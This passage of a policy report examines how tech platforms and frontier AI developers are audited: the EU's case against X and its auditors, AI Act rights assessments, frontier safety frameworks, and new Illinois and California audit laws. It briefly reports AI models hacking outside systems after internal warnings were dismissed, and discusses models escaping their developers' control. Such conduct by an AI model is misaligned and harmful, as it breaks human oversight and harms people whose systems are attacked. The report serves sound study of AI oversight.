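FTI Consulting and the Commission agreed only on deceptive design, and for different reasons. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark on "verified" accounts because anyone could buy one without X meaningfully checking who they were, as SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports. FTI had tested X's pages and found nothing obviously deceptive, but it failed X for having no reliable procedure for detecting manipulative designs. FTI's published explanation does not mention the checkmark.

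FTI reported that every result it tested in X's advertising archive contained the required information. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission found the archive lacked important details, such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it. FTI had also found that a search worked only with an advertiser's exact account name and covered one country at a time. When it tried to retrieve the data automatically, as the law requires X to allow, it received an error message. FTI nevertheless judged X compliant overall.

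The Commission and FTI differ most on researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. FTI had reviewed some applications and found no unreasonable refusals. But it also relied on a written statement from X about how the company would respond to regulators' requests, although this obligation concerns requests from researchers. FTI accepted the lack of documents because no regulator had yet made a request.

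FTI could have known that these verdicts were doubtful. The Commission had announced preliminary findings against X on all three subjects on 12 July 2024, according to EU Reporter, and FTI finished its audit six weeks later. In FTI's defence, it had about five months, whereas the Commission took two years. Although the law gives auditors the right to see all relevant data, X held back information that it considered legally privileged or commercially sensitive. FTI also had to reduce its tests of deceptive design because the relevant X employees were unavailable.

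X seems to have used the audit in its defence. The European Commission (2026) addressed a claim about "the conclusions of the independent audit" in the part of its decision on the advertising archive, but found a breach despite the favourable audit. Most obligations never reach a Commission decision, however, and for those the auditor's verdict may be the only outside judgement the public sees.

### After the fine

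In July 2026 the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the 2025 decision to fine it. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, accusing the Commission of regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

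The decision concerned transparency and deceptive design, and left open whether X had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. That question became more urgent in late 2025 and early 2026, when people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, estimates that Grok produced, and users spread on X, at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Article 34 requires a company to assess such a feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. Vergnolle regards the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the rules on systemic risk work. If the Commission cannot enforce them over child sexual abuse material, which is plainly illegal, it will find it harder to enforce them over content whose harm is disputed.

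### Obligations under investigation

BDO followed normal practice when it refused to judge obligations under investigation. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO all belong, advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was investigating the same obligation. For this reason, in the first round EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's.

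These auditors explained that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. That fear is understandable, and FTI's verdicts on X show that the Commission can contradict an auditor. But an auditor never has all the evidence and only needs to reach reasonable assurance, not certainty.

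Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the law contains no exception for obligations under investigation. The case would be different if Facebook had refused to cooperate, but EY reported that it had cooperated fully. He also points out that an investigation is a reason to look harder. If auditors stop whenever an investigation begins and do not resume until the last appeal is over, companies could go years without an independent opinion on the obligations they are most likely to have broken. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not said whether it accepted the practice.

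X's change of auditor shows how a company can take advantage of this. By hiring a firm that followed the industry's advice, X could expect to avoid a second negative verdict on systemic risk. X may have had other reasons for the change. Some EU laws on financial audits require companies to change auditors regularly to protect independence, but independence is unlikely to have been X's motive, because it had rejected the first auditor's recommendations before replacing it.

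### Whose standards the auditors applied

Many of the DSA's terms are vague. For instance, platforms must suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, but the law does not specify how often that is. Holznagel expected auditors to interpret such terms before testing whether a company complied. EY instead copied the law's wording into its report on Facebook and added definitions from Meta, Facebook's owner, where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpreting its obligations and developing benchmarks.

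This means auditors partly check companies against standards the companies wrote themselves. The audits have at least made some of those standards public. Readers of the audit learned that Facebook counts seven violations in a year as "frequent" and then blocks the person's account within the affected country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

Auditors also treated similar facts differently. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule it examined forbids personalised advertising to people whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to mean the age people gave when signing up. For YouTube, EY reported that the company could tell children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method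 nor an error rate. FTI found that X also relied on the age people gave, and warned that children might therefore see the advertisements.

Auditors who admitted uncertainty sometimes gave harsher verdicts. KPMG wrote that it could not establish whether TikTok's recommendations had responded properly to users' settings throughout the year, because the algorithms kept changing, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY reported that YouTube's settings influenced its recommendations, and it passed YouTube without measuring by how much. The two auditors mainly differed in how much evidence they required, so the verdicts alone don't show that YouTube gave people more control.

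Solarova and colleagues read only four reports, and only the public versions, so some of the missing methods may appear in confidential annexes. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found the same inconsistency when it compared eight platforms on the disclosure of paid posts by influencers. All eight had passed, although their auditors interpreted the obligation differently and tested it with different degrees of care.

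### Recommendation algorithms

The auditors were most cautious about algorithmic systems, which probably matter most for society. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. When auditing systemic risk, most firms checked that a company had a documented procedure, had scored its risks and linked each one to a measure. They did not judge whether the company had found the right risks or whether the measures worked.

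The Commission's detailed rules for audits are partly responsible. They require tests of an algorithm only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance, and most of their provisions on systemic risk concern the company's procedures. Holznagel thinks years of research and press reports about recommendation algorithms should have given auditors such doubts. But there were no agreed standards for judging, for example, how much harm to public debate is acceptable, and if an audit firm had invented one, its client could have challenged it.

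Solarova and colleagues trace the difficulty to methods borrowed from financial auditing. An accountant who inspects a control one day can reasonably expect it to work the next, but a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from new data, and companies constantly experiment with it. The documents an auditor inspects can also be wrong. In one earlier study, TikTok told users that it had recommended a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this explanation for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

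Some researchers propose that auditors create accounts, make them behave like particular kinds of user and record what the platform shows each account. Auditors could repeat this without relying on the company's description of its own system. The method resembles the outsider audits of face analysis software and has similar limits. It can reveal what an algorithm does but not why, and small choices, such as how long each account stays online, can change the result. The researchers work on such methods themselves, so they have some interest in promoting them.

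The Commission has meanwhile addressed the subject itself. In July 2026 it objected to personalised recommendations, endless scrolling and other features on Facebook and Instagram that it considers addictive, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In November it told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Meta's and TikTok's auditors had given no verdict on systemic risk in the first round of audits.

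### What outsiders can see

The DSA's publication rules have made a large amount of material public, and the studies described above would have been impossible without them. But companies decide what to remove before publication, and the Commission has resisted releasing more.

By September 2024 the Commission had refused a request for X's risk assessment, saying that such reports are presumed confidential. X later published a version with parts blacked out. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed with the presumption of confidentiality because the DSA requires companies to publish their risk assessments. She recommended that the Commission at least examine which parts it could release. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission did not do so and that she could only criticise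 it.

The route for vetted researchers to request internal data opened slowly. FTI and BDO both recorded that X had received no such requests up to June 2025. In the meantime, researchers relied on platforms' public data, and X had obstructed access to its own.

### Rights assessments under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and sell or release them, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, policing and migration.

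Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a stand-alone high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

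Amsterdam would probably have had to assess Smart Check, because the city is a public body and the Act treats systems that decide who is eligible for welfare as high-risk. A private company that uses software to rank job applicants would usually not have to do this assessment, although the Act also treats such software as high-risk. Most of the hiring tools that New York's law was meant to cover would therefore not need this assessment in Europe.

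The assessment must describe:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
4. the specific harms they may suffer, taking account of information from the provider
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

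A deployer can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, and build on a data protection assessment it has already made. It must update the assessment when any of these points changes. The assessment produces no score, whereas the score from Canada's questionnaire can trigger extra safeguards. Article 27 also does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, though in Amsterdam that consultation produced the most fundamental objection.

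The deployer must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a form from the Commission's AI Office. The deployer can then start using the system at once, without the authority's approval. The authority can investigate later, and anyone who believes a deployer has broken the Act can complain to it.

The public sees much less of these assessments. Public authorities must enter the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, along with a summary of the assessment's findings, but only regulators can read the entries about policing, migration and border control. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use of a system, and Article 27 gives a person refused a loan by a bank's algorithm no right to read the bank's assessment. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but the explanation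 covers the system's role in one decision, not the wider risks the bank foresaw.

### Why most providers can certify their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For seven of the eight stand-alone areas, including employment, education and welfare, the provider carries out the assessment alone. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

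Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers can certify themselves only if they fully apply official European technical standards. Otherwise they need an assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation approved by a national government. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which for many medical devices already involves a notified body.

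According to the Act's preamble, the legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks of stand-alone AI. This reasoning has some merit. A certifier that knows how to test a lift may not know how to tell whether software marks students unfairly, and New York's experience suggests that a compulsory audit can achieve little when auditors lack good methods. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other areas without a new law.

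The EU system has the same weakness that critics found in Canada's, where departments answer the questions that determine their own duties. A provider can even conclude that its system poses no significant risk, and is therefore not high-risk, when the system falls within a listed area. Regulators can overrule this conclusion, but they first have to find out about it. Article 27 does not make up for the lack of an outside check, because the deployer relies partly on information from the provider.

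### The delay to December 2027

In November 2025, before most of these duties had begun, the Commission proposed changing the AI Act. The amending regulation, in force since July 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Article 27, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave AI in regulated products until August 2028. The Commission's proposal did not change the wording of Article 27, so only the assessment's starting date was in dispute. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, supported by a voluntary code of practice, have applied since August 2025.

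The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality means, and may have to redo the work later. Several countries had also been slow to appoint their regulators, and the Commission wanted to reduce compliance costs, especially for smaller companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, warning that unclear and overlapping rules would put Europe behind its competitors.

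In November 2025 more than 100 civil rights groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law, which they called the largest reversal of digital rights in the EU's history. They feared that companies and governments would go on using AI in policing, welfare and recruitment without the promised safeguards. They also opposed a plan to end the requirement that providers register systems they had declared not to be high-risk, because outsiders could no longer spot doubtful declarations. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the requirement.

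The argument about standards is fairly strong for providers, who would otherwise have to certify their systems against requirements that were still imprecise, but it is much weaker for the assessments that Article 27 requires of deployers. A city does not need a technical standard to describe whom a welfare algorithm will affect, what could go wrong and where people can complain. Canadian departments have published such assessments for years, and Amsterdam made several for Smart Check. Deployers need information from providers, which may be harder to get before the providers' own duties begin, but the EU could have required a simpler assessment in the meantime.

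The delay may also leave some systems permanently exempt. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving the date gives companies another 16 months to release systems that qualify for this exemption. A bank that adopts a credit-scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never have to assess how the system affects the rights of the people it scores.

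## Frontier AI developers: from voluntary safety frameworks to outside audits

The AI Act sorts most systems by their use, such as scoring borrowers or marking students. Sorting by use works less well for the most capable general-purpose models, which have no single use and could be dangerous even before release, for example if stolen. Their developers wrote the first rules for these models, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. California, New York and the EU have since turned parts of these voluntary documents into legal duties, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make developers hire outside auditors.

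### What a framework promises

In a frontier safety framework, a company explains how it will find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI calls its framework a preparedness framework, and Anthropic calls its own a responsible scaling policy. In each, the company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

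Stelling and colleagues describe what a complete framework would contain, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The company:

1. states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm
2. chooses a measurable sign that a model is approaching that limit, such as a test score
3. sets a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign appears
4. stops developing or releasing the model if the safeguards fall short

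Suppose a company tests its models by having them attack simulated computer networks. It might promise to delay the release of any model that breaks into more than one network in ten until its safeguards stop at least 99 per cent of testers' attempts to use it for hacking. An outsider with the test results could check whether the company kept this promise. The company should also be able to explain why 99 per cent is enough to keep the remaining risk below its stated limit.

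Safeguards include securing the model against theft, filtering what people can ask it, and monitoring how they use it. If these are not enough, the company needs evidence that the model itself is safe, for example that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Airlines and nuclear operators learned many of their safety rules from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some of the accidents they fear, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus, would be irreversible. A written limit also makes it easier to notice if a company relaxes its standards when a competitor gets ahead.

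### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared the twelve frameworks with this ideal in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best commitments |
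|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it matched the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. A company could therefore score three times the median by making only commitments that others have already made. The difference is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of AI are still in development.

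Nearly all the companies had the same three gaps. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of, since their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often using words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

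Many promises also left the company free to decide later, using phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a senior risk executive. Some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification.

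One of the six researchers, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that proposed the scoring criteria, so SaferAI was partly applying its own standard. A different group might have chosen other criteria or weighted them differently. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may be doing more or less than it has promised, but outsiders often have nothing else to check. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account.

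### From promise to legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law to require such a framework and has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

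New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports, requires large developers to register with the state, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the state laws in detail.

The EU relies on its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties on models that pose "systemic risk". A developer that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The American laws instead list the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company sets its thresholds, but let the company choose the thresholds.

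A company that breaks its safety framework in California or New York now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can comply without pausing, so the threat of a fine may encourage companies to write vaguer promises.

Neither state requires developers to undergo an outside audit. Both require a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, which Latham & Watkins distinguishes from a requirement to be audited.

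### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. A developer counts as large if it has both trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earned, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

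The Illinois law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois does not license auditors. Unlike the DSA, the law does not limit how many consecutive years a company can keep the same auditor or set a waiting period for firms that have recently sold it other services.

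The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever it publishes under the law. This is much better access than New York City gives auditors of hiring tools. But the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable because a leaked document could help somebody steal a model. However, an auditor without notes may find it hard to show later how it reached a conclusion.

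In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any significant failures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do their job. The report explains the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

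The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the auditor's report, the law again allows redactions. Officials may therefore know little more than the public unless they obtain the full version in a lawsuit.

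The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to have an audit, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of revenue, whereas the DSA's maximum of 6 per cent would be $30 million. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. A bad audit does not allow the state to stop a release, and the developer does not have to carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has refused. The DSA requires platforms to do one or the other.

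Legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. The Daily Herald reported that the amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic thus helped shape a law under which it will probably be audited, though the clearer qualifications may also improve the audits.

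### A company's own promises as the standard

Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, regards the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to describe how they manage risk to requiring them to prove that their procedures work. This is only partly true, because the audit covers the law's provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures, but not its separate provisions on incident reports and whistleblower protection.

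The developer must follow its framework, so an auditor can check whether it did. An outsider can't check this by reading the published framework. If the developer promised to test before release whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the results and compare their dates with the release date. The auditor can also find out whether the executive responsible for approving the release saw the results.

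But the law sets no standard for the framework's quality. The framework has to describe how the company defines its thresholds, but the company may define them loosely. If the frameworks of 2028 resemble those that SaferAI scored, auditors will often have to decide whether a company has kept a promise that is too vague to test. EY had the same difficulty when it audited Facebook under the DSA using definitions supplied by Meta, Facebook's owner. A careful auditor could still report that a promise was too vague, and publishing that finding might embarrass the company into being more specific.

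### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about people who audit AI, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called "independent verification organizations". By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving them and procedures for withdrawing approval. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough experts and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge those companies market rates, but its fees may not depend on the result.

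Under the law, no company has to hire such an organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the scheme voluntary. A company may still have reason to use it, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

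According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors, one for meeting minimum legal requirements and another for systems that go well beyond them. The final law gives this work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

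The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law must be on a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules. Auditors may not:

- audit a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- check their own earlier work
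- seek a job with the company during the audit
- assign somebody who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead. An auditor must also tell the company what it could not examine, including significant gaps in its access. Such disclosure would have been useful in New York City, where readers of an audit often couldn't tell how poor the data were. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company. The public can look up the auditor's name, qualifications and methods, and report misconduct, without learning what any audit found.

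California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois has no similar penalty for careless auditors, so California's rules could also help in Illinois if the same firms work in both states.

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part, according to Newsday (2026). The administration did not publish the rules for these reviews, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about it, as Nolan (2026) reported in August. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked for the rules to be made public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

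On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

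*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, management overruled employees who had noticed the problem, much as Google's managers made the final decision in their dispute with Timnit Gebru. Outside auditors and an independent board could help in such a case if the people who raise warnings can reach them.

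### How the four arrangements compare

| | Illinois law | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | No legal duty |
| Independence | No financial interest; fee not tied to result | The same rule on fees; auditor free of the company's control | Bans on conflicting interests, self-review and job-seeking | Calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight |
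| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | No legal right |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | Public register; audit report goes to the company | No legal duty |
| Consequences | Penalties of up to $3 million per violation | Loss of approved status | Removal from the register; referral for enforcement | None in law |

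California has the most detailed rules on who counts as independent, but only Illinois gives auditors a right of access and the public a right to see a report. The two approaches would work better together. A developer could satisfy the Illinois law by hiring a California-approved auditor, but it is not required to do so.

The accord adds little that outsiders can enforce. It could still matter if a signatory's board takes it seriously, or if journalists later ask each company to name its outside evaluator. A specific public promise gives critics something to cite, as Google's pledge on weapons did.

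### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a more detailed plan, in which auditors would verify what developers say about safety and security and judge their practices against outside standards. Its 48 contributors came from universities, research groups and companies, and did not all endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits.

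The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because testing a released model does not reveal whether thieves could copy an unreleased one or whether managers ignore warnings. Auditors would interview staff and have access to the inside of models, records of training and decisions, and information on how the company divides its computing power. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction and encouragement of self-harm.

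Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How much confidence an audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly covers a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Relies less on the company's statements, uses more non-public information and considers risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
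| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at Level 1 might confirm that a chatbot refuses certain requests in the version the company supplied. That finding would be of little use if the company had supplied a safer version than the one its customers use. An auditor at Level 4 could rule out such a substitution, but the techniques for doing so still need research.

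The Illinois audit is hard to assign to a single level. It resembles Level 2 because it covers internal controls and uses confidential documents. But the law requires the auditor to judge compliance, which an auditor might do mostly from the company's paperwork, without testing a model. Two auditors could therefore produce similar-looking reports that deserve very different amounts of confidence. Printing the level on each report would help readers tell such reports apart.

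Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An audit can become misleading within days if the developer adjusts the model or users find new uses for it. They recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, along with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes faster. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a developer could release several models between reports.

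To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry. X's change of auditor under the DSA shows why such rules might be needed. An official body would also inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies. California's register is a small step toward this kind of oversight.

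### Whether anyone can do the audits yet

The most practical objection to compulsory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may be too close to the developers. Suitable firms will also have few possible clients, because few companies train frontier models. Losing one client could seriously harm an auditor's business, which makes it harder for the auditor to publish unfavorable findings.

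Auditors also lack agreed standards for assessing catastrophic risks from AI, although Illinois tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and there is little agreement about which risks are most important. An auditor could therefore follow every professional rule and still approve a company that had tested for the wrong thing. In New York City, employers were able to publish audits based on random scores.

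Defenders can reply that much of the Illinois audit does not depend on perfect tests. An experienced auditor can use documents and interviews to find out whether a company carried out the checks it promised and whether anyone with authority read the results. Firms that audit cybersecurity already do similar work. The findings could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, though they would not prove that a model was safe.

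The 2028 start date also gives auditors time to prepare, and they have more reason to train staff once they know that companies will have to hire them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict conditions, which is a good answer to the worry about secrets. They are less reassuring about quality. They list maintaining standards and quickly increasing the number of auditors as two separate problems, and adding auditors in a hurry could make it harder to maintain standards.

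Legal caution may limit what auditors learn. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. X withheld documents from its DSA auditor partly on grounds of privilege. Cooley also tells clients that an audit can find weaknesses before they lead to an investigation. A well-advised company might therefore welcome a thorough auditor but be careful about what it writes down.

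### Catastrophes and everyday harms

The American state laws cover only "catastrophic risk". In Illinois this means a foreseeable and significant risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

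Most of the harms described in earlier sections would fall outside the law's definition. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves over a year would not count, because these would be separate incidents and none of the three conditions would apply. A model that rejected thousands of job applicants because of their race would not count either. The law also excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government, so an Illinois auditor would probably have no reason to examine how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks.

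Critics therefore worry that audits will concentrate on disasters that may never happen while people suffer ordinary harms now. A company could also advertise a favourable audit as proof that its product is safe, even if the auditor never examined discrimination or effects on children.

One reply is that other laws deal with ordinary harms. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not a frontier model causes it, and a court can order compensation for the victim afterwards. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic in the same way, which is a reason to check precautions beforehand. This justifies a special law for catastrophes but doesn't show that ordinary harms already receive enough attention. New York City's audits reached few employers, and the EU has postponed its rights assessments.

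The January proposal covers both mistakes that harm individual users and social effects such as addiction. An auditor already inside a company could examine these as well at modest extra cost. Illinois could add them by amending the law, though each extra subject would need its own experts and standards.

### The computing threshold

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois law counts both the original training and any later training by the developer. Legislators meant the threshold to identify the most capable models, but it measures only how much computation went into training.

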